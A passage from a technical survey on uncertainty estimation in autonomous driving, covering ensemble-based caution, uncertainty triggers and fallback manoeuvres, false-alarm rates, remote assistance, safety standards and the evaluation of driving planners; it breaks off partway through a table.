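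Their ensemble takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs a raw score for a collision. The planner uses the mean and standard deviation of the networks' scores:

pessimistic collision probability = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

collision penalty = weight × pessimistic probability × speed²

The function L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ) turns a raw score into a probability, and λ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. If the mean score is −2 and the networks agree exactly, the probability is 0.12. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 1, it rises to 0.5. The vehicle would then have to roughly halve its speed to bring the penalty back down. Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation before applying L because L flattens out near 0 and 1, so computing it afterwards would hide disagreement between networks with extreme scores.

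The vehicle slows because the penalty contains the square of the speed. To test whether it would have slowed just as much without an uncertainty estimate, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant in a simulated drone. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and the final flying worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer but left the drone far below its target speed. The real estimate gave a better compromise between crash speed and progress, which suggests that it contained information about the drone's surroundings.

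The results on real vehicles were more modest. During training, a radio-controlled car with a target speed of 1.2 m/s had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s when it used the uncertainty estimate. After training, it finished almost 70% of its runs without a collision, whether or not it used the estimate, so the benefit was limited to training. The evidence comes from only two training runs for each version.

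### Penalising unfamiliar futures

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) wanted a driving policy that could learn without crashing. They used 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a Californian motorway, with 5,596 vehicle trajectories. One network, a world model, learned to predict how the scene around a car would change after each action. A second network then learned to drive entirely within those predictions.

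The danger is that the driving network finds actions for which the world model wrongly predicts a good result. In a simulator or on a road, trying such an action would expose the mistake and supply data to correct it. A fixed set of recordings cannot. Henaff and colleagues therefore ran the world model several times with dropout at each predicted step, and added a penalty for the variance of its predictions. The training objective was

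sum over future steps of (driving cost + λ × disagreement)

The driving cost measured closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings. Without the disagreement penalty, the predicted driving cost was only 0.05, but this low value came from errors in the world model. Disagreement was 1,081, and the policy completed none of its test runs. With the penalty, the predicted cost rose to 0.13, disagreement fell to 0.4, and the best version completed 74.8% of runs, compared with 16.2% for a car that kept its speed and direction.

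In the tests, the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react, which probably made collisions more likely than in real traffic. The trained policy braked, accelerated and steered to avoid other cars.

The penalty applies to unfamiliar situations, though, not to speed. On a motorway where the recorded cars keep moving, stopping in the lane is unfamiliar, so the penalty may discourage it. The penalty also excludes aleatoric uncertainty. If other drivers are unpredictable in a way that the recordings cover well, the world model's dropout runs will all predict the same range of possible futures, and the penalty will stay low. Any caution then has to come from the ordinary cost term for being close to other cars.

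### Rejecting unfamiliar actions

A series of papers from Sweden uses disagreement between models to reject actions. The first, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), applied the method to a one-way motorway. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied it to crossing traffic.

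The driving agent has ten networks, each of which estimates the total future reward of actions such as going ahead, giving way or following a particular car. Each estimate is the sum of a part that learns and a part with fixed random weights. In situations that are common in training, the learning part comes to compensate for the random part, and the ten estimates converge. In rare situations it has had too little training to do this, so the estimates remain scattered. This reduces the risk that all the networks produce the same confident estimate for a situation that was absent from training.

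The agent rejects an action if the standard deviation of the ten estimates is more than 0.2 times their mean. Hoel and colleagues chose that limit because the ratio was below 0.15 for 99% of the agent's choices in familiar tests. If the agent rejects every action, the car brakes hard to give way.

Without the limit, the trained agent occasionally collided in 100 test runs that resembled its training. With the limit, it had no collisions, though that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. In training, the other cars' target speeds were between 8 and 12 m/s. When the researchers raised them to as much as 20 m/s, the limit prevented most of the collisions, and the agent used the emergency action more often as the speed rose.

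*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) measures disagreement between networks separately from chance. Each of its ten networks estimates the whole range of rewards that might follow an action. The width of that range measures aleatoric uncertainty, for example about whether a hidden car is approaching, and the differences between the networks' estimates measure epistemic uncertainty. When either is too high, a simulated 12 m truck stops before the junction if it still can. The table shows the results in dense traffic, averaged over five trained agents with 1,000 test runs each.

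| Limits in use | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Moderate limit on chance | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Moderate limits on chance and disagreement | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Strict limit on chance only | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Most of the delay came from the limit on chance. Adding the limit on disagreement removed the remaining collisions with another 1.7 s of delay, while removing them with a stricter limit on chance added 23.9 s. So even in familiar traffic, disagreement revealed some dangerous cases that the measure of chance handled only with a much longer delay.

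When crossing cars drove at up to 25 m/s, compared with 15 m/s in training, a strict enough limit on disagreement stopped collisions from increasing. But more runs reached the 100 s time limit with the truck still waiting. The simulated cars did not react to the truck, so collisions were more frequent than they would be with drivers who brake.

The truck's caution in these tests comes from the backup action, which an engineer chose. In a separate test with sparse traffic, the researchers removed the backup and trained a single network to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. It learned to slow down where buildings or other obstacles hid the crossing road. Collisions fell from 10.8% to 0.1%, and the crossing time rose from 15.8 s to 24.0 s. This pessimistic objective led to slow driving because a slow approach leaves room to stop and the reward, unlike RIP's scores, includes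 a penalty for collisions.

### Why exploration reverses the sign

In both junction studies, the ensemble leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions during training, though it is later used to block them. At the start of each training run, the software picks one of the ten networks at random and follows its estimates for the whole run. If the networks disagree about an action, some of them will rate it too highly, so the agent eventually tries it.

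An exploration bonus does the same thing more explicitly. Suppose a familiar action has an average estimated reward of 5 with a spread of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an average of 4 with a spread of 3.

| Rule | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Average plus spread (exploration) | 5.5 | 7 |
| Average minus spread (pessimism) | 4.5 | 1 |

The two rules use the same estimates but choose opposite actions. The plus sign makes sense in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and provides a training example. If the unfamiliar action turns out well, the agent can use it in later runs. On a public road, a bad result can injure someone, and the car may never meet the same situation again. Optimism after training can make a car fail often, as with the best-case rule, which had a 6% success rate on CARNOVEL roundabouts.

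Permanent pessimism also has a drawback, because a vehicle that avoids every unfamiliar action never collects the data that would make those actions familiar. Kahn and colleagues' real drone crashed less when it used the uncertainty estimate, but it did not perform as well as the version without the estimate. They suggest that the method may have settled on a poor strategy because it did not seek out better ones, or that the uncertainty estimates may have been too high. They propose adding optimistic exploration while keeping the caution about speed.

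### Asking for help in training

An agent in training can also respond to uncertainty by letting an expert drive. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues tested this at CARLA junctions without traffic lights in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The expert was CARLA's rule-based traffic software, which has exact information about every vehicle. The agent asked for advice when either type of uncertainty was high compared with its own recent values. It followed the expert for five steps and then had to drive alone for at least five. After training, the agent drove without the expert.

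With advice available for half of the training, the success rate rose from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. The spread between runs was about 3 to 7 percentage points, so these gains are plausible but not large. Advice given one step at a time did not improve the success rate, perhaps because a single action does not show the agent a whole manoeuvre. When advice was available for three quarters of the training, success fell to 64% and 47%, lower than without any advice.

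Abouelazm and colleagues varied the amount and length of the advice, but they did not test an agent that received the same amount at random times. The comparison therefore does not show that uncertainty is a good guide to when advice helps.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) includes a comparison of that kind for a related method. A teacher network with complete information about a simulated motorway guides a student network that has noisy, incomplete observations. A coefficient sets how strongly the student must copy the teacher. In the adaptive version, five other networks predict the student's next observation, and the coefficient rises when their predictions disagree. In the simplest alternative, the coefficient falls linearly over training.

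In the hardest setting, each nearby vehicle had a 50% chance of being hidden at every step. The table shows each method's return, which combines speed, lane-keeping and collisions, averaged over three training runs.

| Guidance | Average return | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Adaptive, from disagreement | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Constant, weak | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Constant, stronger | 105.6 | 74.7 |
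| Straight-line decrease | 116.5 | 103.3 |

The adaptive coefficient fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, even though half the traffic was hidden. Haklidir attributes this to what the five networks predict, which is the student's next observation. A hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros in both the observation the networks receive and the one they must predict, so they can agree on the next observation without having any information about that vehicle.

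The adaptive method looked better with less hidden traffic, but most of those results come from one training run per method. Haklidir proposes making the five networks predict the complete scene, which the simulator can supply during training. They would then have to estimate where the hidden vehicles are, and their estimates could differ. Haklidir has not yet tested this change.

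## Uncertainty thresholds, fallback manoeuvres and calls for help

Engineers can also leave the planner as it is and add a trigger, a rule that slows the car, stops it or calls a person when an uncertainty score gets too high. A trigger requires no retraining, so a company can add one to a finished driving network. Its value depends on how often it goes off for no reason, and on whether the car's response is safer than carrying on.

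### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a score, a threshold, a time window, an action and a rule for returning to normal. *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a supervisory system for driving networks and compares it with a plain uncertainty trigger. The trigger monitors SparseDriveV2, a network that rates many candidate paths 20 times a second.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Score | How evenly the network rates its top 32 paths, and how close the top two are |
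| Threshold | About 0.923, chosen on 40 separate routes |
| Time window | Three high scores in a row (0.15 s) |
| Action | Brake at 2.5 m/s² along the planned path, then stop if the alarm lasts |
| Return to normal | Five low scores in a row (0.25 s) |

This score is a limited measure of uncertainty. It is high when there are several equally good ways past a parked van, even though none of them is dangerous. It may also stay low when the car encounters something the network has never processed before, such as a canopied cargo bicycle, because the network's output can still strongly favour one path.

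The time window filters out brief spikes. If each update independently had a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, the chance of three given updates all doing so would be one in a million. Real errors tend to last for many updates, so the benefit is much smaller. The window also makes the trigger miss more dangers. If each update independently has a 90% chance of catching a real danger, the chance that three given updates all catch it is only 73%. In one of the published examples, the warning never lasted for three updates, and the car hit a pedestrian.

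The rule for returning to normal driving prevents the car from applying and releasing the brakes several times a second when the uncertainty score hovers around the threshold. But it can also keep the car stopped, because a stationary car's cameras may keep recording almost the same scene, so the score may never fall.

On 160 simulated routes in CARLA, the trigger lowered the share of routes completed successfully from 63.8% to 46.3%. The share fell by 15 percentage points on ordinary routes and by 20 on matching routes with unusual hazards, where a measure of uncertainty should help most. The driving score, which gives credit for partial progress, barely changed, rising from 66.7 to 67.6.

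This was not an entirely fair test of the trigger, however, because the braking plan replaced the network's plan only if it scored higher in a separate, rule-based check. A network plan with the maximum score in that check therefore stayed in use no matter how uncertain the network was.

### Slowing down or switching over

A graded response adjusts normal driving as the score rises, for example by lowering the speed or lengthening the gap, while a switch replaces normal driving with something else.

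A false alarm is much less disruptive if the car only slows down than if it stops. If the car slows from 15 to 12 m/s for 4 s, it loses about 0.8 s, and its stopping distance falls from 26 m to 18 m. Braking to a full stop at 3 m/s² and then accelerating at 2 m/s² delays the car by at least 6 s and may surprise the driver behind. A graded response therefore suits a sensitive trigger. But slowing down may not be enough, because a car travelling at 12 m/s will still hit an object it never detects, though with 36% less energy.

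Each kind of switch relies on different parts of the system.

| Switch | What must still work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | Sensors and object detection | It may miss the same objects as the main planner |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and basic steering | The car becomes an obstacle |
| Pull over | Detection to the side and rear, and a free space | Changing lanes may be riskier than stopping |
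| Remote assistance | A data link and a free operator | Help takes seconds or minutes |
| Handover to a driver | An attentive driver | The driver needs time to understand the scene |

Engineers can combine these responses in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems with methods from operations research, recommends narrowing the permitted actions when a score crosses a hard threshold. If the problem persists, the system falls back on a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, it needs a person's approval to act. In a car, this might mean a lower top speed, then a backup controller, then a stop and a call for help. Michelmore and colleagues' simulated car also responded in stages, slowing at one confidence level and braking at a lower one.

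### The false-alarm sum

Suppose that one 4 s window in 100,000 comes just before a failure, such as a collision. An hour of driving contains 900 windows, so the car has a failure about once every 111 hours. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of normal windows raises about 9 false alarms an hour. Over 100,000 windows, it raises on average about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, or about 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

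To keep false alarms down to one per ten hours, the detector can wrongly flag only one normal window in 9,000, or 0.011%. That limit is 90 times stricter than 1%, yet there would still be about 12 false alarms for each true one. This ratio assumes that the detector still catches 90% of failures, but it would probably catch fewer, because a threshold high enough to prevent most false alarms also misses more real failures.

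The sum counts each flagged window as a separate alarm. But one confusing stretch of roadworks might produce ten flagged windows in a row, so passengers would experience fewer but longer interruptions than the sum implies.

The ratio of false alarms to true ones limits how drastic the car's response can be. At 1,100 to one, responding to every alarm reduces harm overall only if a needless response does less than about 1/1,100 of the harm that a needed one prevents. Slowing by 3 m/s on a city street probably meets that condition, but stopping in a motorway lane may not.

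Engineers can measure false alarms far more easily than missed failures. If the windows were independent, 30 hours of normal driving without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 9,000 windows. Thirty failures would be a small sample for estimating the detection rate, and collecting them would take more than 3,000 hours.

Another approach is to limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole drive. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a car would almost certainly have at least one every hour. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence and sets its threshold so that the probability of any false alarm during an episode is at most a chosen α. If α is 5% and an episode is an hour's drive, at most about one drive in 20 should have a false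 alarm. The monitor checks a barrier certificate, which is a learned function meant to show that the vehicle will stay within a safe region. The guarantee limits false alarms when the certificate is valid, but does not ensure that the monitor will detect an invalid certificate in time.

### How well uncertainty foretells failure

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, report results from a large number of simulated drives. All the vehicles in their simulator shared one network. During training, half of the vehicles were rewarded only for driving to their goals. The other half also earned a reward for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, as measured with five dropout passes. This extra reward made the ordinary vehicles practise the situations they handled worst.

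The researchers then tested the network on 10,000 recorded scenes and sorted about 113,000 drives by uncertainty. A drive failed if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate was 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth of drives and 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. A simple curve fitted on separate scenes converted the uncertainty into failure probabilities with a calibration error of only 0.014.

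Uncertainty was therefore linked to failure, but it would make a poor alarm on its own. If a trigger flagged the most uncertain tenth of drives, 85% of its alarms would be false. It would catch at least two fifths of the failures, since collisions, road departures and unfinished drives together made up at most 3.6% of all drives. The comparison covers whole drives, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rose early enough to help prevent a failure.

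Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty only to shape the training. The finished network drives with a single pass and no uncertainty estimate. It reached its goal slightly more often than a network trained by ordinary self-play (99.72% against 99.64%) but collided slightly more often (2.25% against 1.92%).

In 2020, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each planner and checked the planner's uncertainty 4 s before the crash. Disagreement between RIP's networks about the chosen plan was a useful warning, but the likelihood score from a single network was not. A car travelling at 15 m/s can stop within 4 s. With only 50 crashes, though, even a detector that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The crashes also happened on kinds of road that were absent from training, where disagreement between networks should be most informative.

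*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to estimate directly the probability that an end-to-end driving network's plan leads to a collision. The small network reads the internal features that the driving network uses for its own plan and for other road users' movements. In tests on nuScenes recordings, a plan counted as a collision if it came within a set safety distance of another road user's recorded path. With features from a driving network called VAD, CATPlan found half of these cases with a precision of 45.6%, so slightly more than half of its alarms were false. With features from UniAD, the precision was 31.3%.

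These figures depend heavily on how common the collisions were. They made up 6.2% of the VAD test data, which implies that CATPlan wrongly flagged about 3.9% of the safe plans. If it performed equally well where one window in 100,000 precedes a failure, it would raise nearly 8,000 false alarms for each true one. In a simulated test in which 46% of the samples were collisions, its precision at the same detection rate was 67.5%, although it separated collisions from safe plans less well (an AUROC of 71%, compared with 92% for VAD on nuScenes).

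CATPlan also depends on the driving network's perception. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, and CATPlan then failed to predict the collision. Xiong and colleagues found that results were nearly perfect when the training and test data came from the same driving sequences, and much worse on new ones. A company that tests a trigger on streets from its training data could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

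An alarm can also combine doubt about the scene with doubt about the plan. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates how unusual a scene is from the planner's internal features, and uses a second network to estimate the risk that the plan will cause a collision or take the car off the road. The system treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan is certain. It is therefore designed to flag both dense traffic at a left turn, which is familiar but difficult, and an unfamiliar junction where the planner is wrongly confident.

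The combined system caught 90.5% of unsafe cases in simulation, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the car drove through it without a violation, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. Their separate test of collision prediction better shows how the system would work as a trigger. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the collisions that were the car's fault, the system also flagged 58% of collision-free cases if other vehicles reacted to the car and 63% if they did not, so a car that stopped at every alarm would be stationary much of the time. A simpler confidence score flagged 83% of collision-free cases in both settings.

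How far ahead a monitor looks also affects its false alarms. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor wrongly rejected 1% of normal behaviour when it looked one step ahead and 11% when it looked six steps ahead. With the shortest horizons, it reacted too late to real problems, and a horizon of four steps gave the best compromise.

Few studies test whether acting on an alarm prevents the crash. *Dual Stress* (2026), which monitors a model predictive controller, replayed 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and this prevented 82 of them. But the experiment did not compare this with equally hard braking at other times. Hard braking prevents many collisions whatever prompts it, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed.

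### What sets off AutoAgent0

Despite its more elaborate response, AutoAgent0's own trigger does not measure the driving network's uncertainty. It uses the same rule-based check that decided whether the uncertainty trigger's braking plans could take effect. The check compares each proposed path with a map and with objects from a separate detector, and computes

score = gates × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane-keeping) / 12

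The gates set the score to zero if the path would soon hit something or end off the road. The other three terms run from 0 to 1. The system rejects paths that score below 0.43, including any path that fails completely on two of the three terms, which scores at most 5/12 ≈ 0.42. A path that comes too close to another vehicle but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12 ≈ 0.58 and passes.

This check can catch confident mistakes, because it rejects a path that crosses a detected pedestrian even when the driving network gives that path high confidence. When it rejects every path the network proposes, a vision-language model uses the camera images to choose a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or going around an obstacle. The car follows the resulting path only if it passes the rules, and brakes if no path does.

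*AutoAgent0* reports what each part contributed on 200 CARLA routes, half of them with unusual hazards.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule check, then braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rule check prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because the car could only brake. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collision rate compared with braking. Even in the full system, some cars avoided a collision but then stopped permanently, particularly where there was too little room to pass. When perfect information from the simulator replaced the detector's output, the success rate rose to 90.3%, so perception errors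 still caused many of the remaining failures.

In a test on 34 routes, the threshold led to fewer collisions but more stops. Nearly all the cars that ran out of time had stopped or almost stopped.

| Threshold | Collisions | Cars that ran out of time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 77% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 65% |

The strictest setting prevented every collision but left about a third of the cars stranded. Chance may have influenced the choice of 0.43 as the threshold, since there were four collisions at 0.40 and five at 0.45.

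The simulator also paused while AutoAgent0's vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took 4.2 s. A real car would keep moving, and at 15 m/s it would travel 63 m in that time. It would need to brake before consulting the model, and the results do not show how well that would work.

### Calling for help

Filos and colleagues also built AdaRIP, a version of RIP that can get help from an expert. After choosing a plan, it calculates the variance of the networks' scores for that plan. If the variance exceeds a threshold, an expert supplies a different plan and the car follows it. The system adds the scene and the expert's plan to its data and updates the networks, so it should need less help with similar scenes later. DAgger, by contrast, does not use uncertainty to decide when to consult the expert.

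On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, AdaRIP's success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues choose the threshold to give a set rate of missed failures, but this doesn't control the number of calls for help. They do not solve the problem of networks losing old skills as they learn new ones. Their expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately and is never occupied with another car.

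A remote human operator cannot respond in time to prevent a collision that is 4 s away. If the video takes 0.2 s to arrive and the operator needs 10 s to understand the scene and choose an action, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 153 m in that time. Remote assistance is therefore useful for a car that has already stopped or is moving slowly, such as one that needs to know whether it may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

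The number of operators a company needs depends on the false-alarm rate. If 1,000 cars each call nine times an hour and a call takes 30 s, the company needs at least 75 operators working without a break. If each car calls once in ten hours, the fleet makes 100 calls an hour, and one operator would be busy 83% of the time. But because calls arrive at random, the average wait would be about 150 s, assuming typical variation in call length. A second operator would cut it to about 6 s.

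That calculation assumes the cars call independently. If a power cut turns off a district's traffic lights and 200 cars call at once, two operators need 50 minutes to answer them all. Each car must therefore be able to wait safely without help.

Handing control to a driver in the car doesn't require a data link, but it still takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 s to respond to a takeover request before the car starts its own emergency stop. The system must keep driving during this time, and at 30 m/s the car travels 300 m in 10 s.

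### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is safe only if the car can carry it out with the parts that still work and ends up somewhere safe. Stopping is the manoeuvre the car is most often still able to carry out, but whether the place where it stops is safe depends on the road.

Suppose the car stops in a motorway lane. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 45 + 75 = 120 m to stop. On a straight, empty road, the driver will probably see the car in time, but if the car has stopped 80 m beyond a blind bend, the driver cannot stop before reaching it. Stopping is also a bad choice on a level crossing, in a junction or in front of a fire station.

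Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but relies more on its sensors. If a rear-facing camera has failed, changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder may be more dangerous than stopping in lane. If the front lidar has failed and the cameras still work, pulling over slowly may be better. The right fallback depends on the cause of the alarm, which a single uncertainty score does not indicate.

The car also has to keep checking its surroundings during the manoeuvre. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. AutoAgent0's software keeps checking for new hazards during a recovery manoeuvre and can interrupt the manoeuvre, but its final fallback, braking, does not have to pass the rule check.

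Planning ahead makes a safe stop more likely. If the next 500 m of road is a tunnel with no hard shoulder, a car with a rising but still moderate uncertainty score could stop before the entrance. If it stopped only after the score crossed a high threshold, it might stop inside the tunnel.

### Standards and rules

Engineers usually call the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. "Minimal" is relative to the alternatives, so stopping in a traffic lane can qualify if no safer option is available.

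ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector mistaking a white trailer for the sky, while ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are expected to find the conditions that lead to unsafe behaviour, reduce the risk, and search for conditions they have not thought of, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can reduce the risk by restricting when the system may be used or by handing control to a driver. An uncertainty trigger can do either, but the manufacturer still has to show that it works.

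The United Nations adopted the first international rules for fully automated cars on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The UN Regulation, No. 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' listing, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

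The vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that do not. A system that needs such a person must check that they are ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Shortly before the vote, a draft amendment from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. The newer term is weaker, since a mitigated risk is lower than before but not necessarily the lowest possible.

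UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and prove that their simulations and other test environments are credible. Both needless stops and missed dangers can injure people, so evidence about a trigger should presumably cover both. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, when a fleet drives enough hours to reveal failures too rare to appear in testing.

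## What driving experiments show about caution and safety

Systems that estimate uncertainty usually score better in driving tests than the systems they build on. More careful driving could explain this, but a car can also score better because its forecasts are more accurate, or because it picks a better path at the same speed. Few experiments distinguish these explanations.

### What a convincing test needs

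Caution should be tested in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions affect what happens next, because being cautious changes the situation the car faces. For example, a car that slows for a cyclist beside a van has a different view half a second later.

Researchers should also run the same planner with and without the uncertainty estimate, because if a new system has a larger network too, a higher score doesn't show which change helped. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) tests a controller for junctions without traffic lights at five levels of uncertainty about the other driver. It compares the full controller with one that treats its best estimate as certain (certainty equivalence) and one that keeps fixed safety margins. The fixed-margin version is a useful comparison because a car can be cautious without estimating uncertainty.

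Collision counts mean little without speeds, gaps and progress, because a car can avoid collisions by staying still. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that refines the plans of existing driving networks. When the researchers removed the term that rewards progress, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car moved forward much less. Raw counts can also understate an improvement. On 220 routes with the driving network VAD, the refinement software cut collisions by 17%, from 117 to 97, but the car also drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31%.

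Experiments also need enough runs to detect a difference in collision rates. If an uncertainty estimate halves the collision rate from 10% to 5%, researchers need about 430 independent runs with it and 430 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700 of each. Using the same routes for both versions reduces these numbers, but the same network trained twice may drive differently, so researchers also need to repeat the training several times. *MOVER* (2026) trained its planning method three times and raised the average driving score by 0.6 points and the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, a gain the paper calls statistically unresolved.

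### Why offline scores are a poor substitute

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, so many researchers rely on open-loop error measures. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested how well these measures predict closed-loop driving. They built 82 variants of one driving network with different image encoders, sensors and lengths of training, and randomly switched off units in some of them to get a wide range of quality. The variants then drove in CARLA on Longest6, a set of 36 routes that average 1.5 km.

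Two error measures that looked promising in simpler towns correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best existing measure reached 0.61, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in driving score between models.

Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors on frames where the model was uncertain:

weighted error = average of (variance^γ × error)

The variance comes from repeated passes with dropout, and γ sets how much it counts. A combination of such errors correlated with the driving score at 0.69, and using an ensemble instead of dropout raised the correlation to 0.80.

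The weighting probably helps because most recorded driving is uneventful, so an ordinary average consists largely of frames that almost any network handles well. Weighting gives difficult frames more influence. It works even when the uncertainty comes from a single fixed model, with correlations of 0.67 using weights from a network after 10 rounds of training and 0.73 after 40. The variance therefore seems to reflect how hard a scene is for all the models more than gaps in what a particular model has learned.

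The correlation may be lower for unrelated systems, because the 82 models are closely related and Aich and colleagues optimised how they combined the errors. When they tried the measure on small real vehicles, it did best in short staged tests with traffic lights and toys crossing the path, but the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better on a longer outdoor route. Small open-loop gains, such as those Gao and colleagues found for UniUncer, are therefore weak evidence of safer driving.

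### One planner with three predictors

Shah and colleagues changed only the forecasts given to their planner. These came from Trajectron++, from HAICU, or from a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. The planner keeps the car out of a region around each vehicle's predicted position. They tested it in nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark made from recorded traffic, with simulated road users that reacted to the car.

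| Predictor and horizon | Overall score | Progress | Time to collision | Final prediction error | Typical stated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, 3 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.9 s | 0.81 m | 0.20 m |
| HAICU, 3 s | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.4 s | 0.91 m | 0.17 m |
| Constant velocity, 3 s | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.7 s | 1.35 m | 0.14 m |
| Trajectron++, 8 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.2 s | 10.22 m | 2.4 m |
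| HAICU, 8 s | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.5 s | 12.44 m | 0.95 m |
| Constant velocity, 8 s | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.77 | 1.7 s | 9.07 m | 0.14 m |

The ± figures are standard errors. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current velocity, so a longer time is safer. The prediction error is for the best of five sampled forecasts. The last column gives the standard deviation of a round Gaussian with the same entropy as the average forecast.

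At 8 s, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over constant velocity is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the differences at 3 s are no clearer. The times to collision are even less certain, with standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.75 s.

The car had its best driving score at 8 s with HAICU, even though HAICU's forecasts were the least accurate. Shah and colleagues attribute this to better-calibrated distributions, citing HAICU's average negative log-likelihood of 1.95, compared with 3.29 for Trajectron++. But both predictors had a calibration error of 0.13 at 8 s. The constant-velocity forecasts had a negative log-likelihood of about 1,720, because their spread was 14 cm when they were often wrong by metres, yet the car still scored 0.72 with them. Neither negative log-likelihood nor calibration error ranks the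 three predictors in the order of their driving scores.

HAICU's predictions had much lower stated uncertainty than Trajectron++'s. The car using HAICU made more progress and had a longer time to collision, so larger margins do not explain the result either.

The comparison also cannot show the value of passing on class uncertainty, because nuPlan supplies no class probabilities and HAICU ran without them. HAICU's lead here may come from its shared network, which gave it most of its advantage in earlier tests.

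### Stating more or less uncertainty

Shah and colleagues multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from 0.25 to 5 before the planner used them. This changes the planner's margins but not the predicted positions. Dividing a covariance by three reduces the standard deviation by 42%.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU score | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
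| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.3 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.4 s | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 2.3 s | 0.58 |
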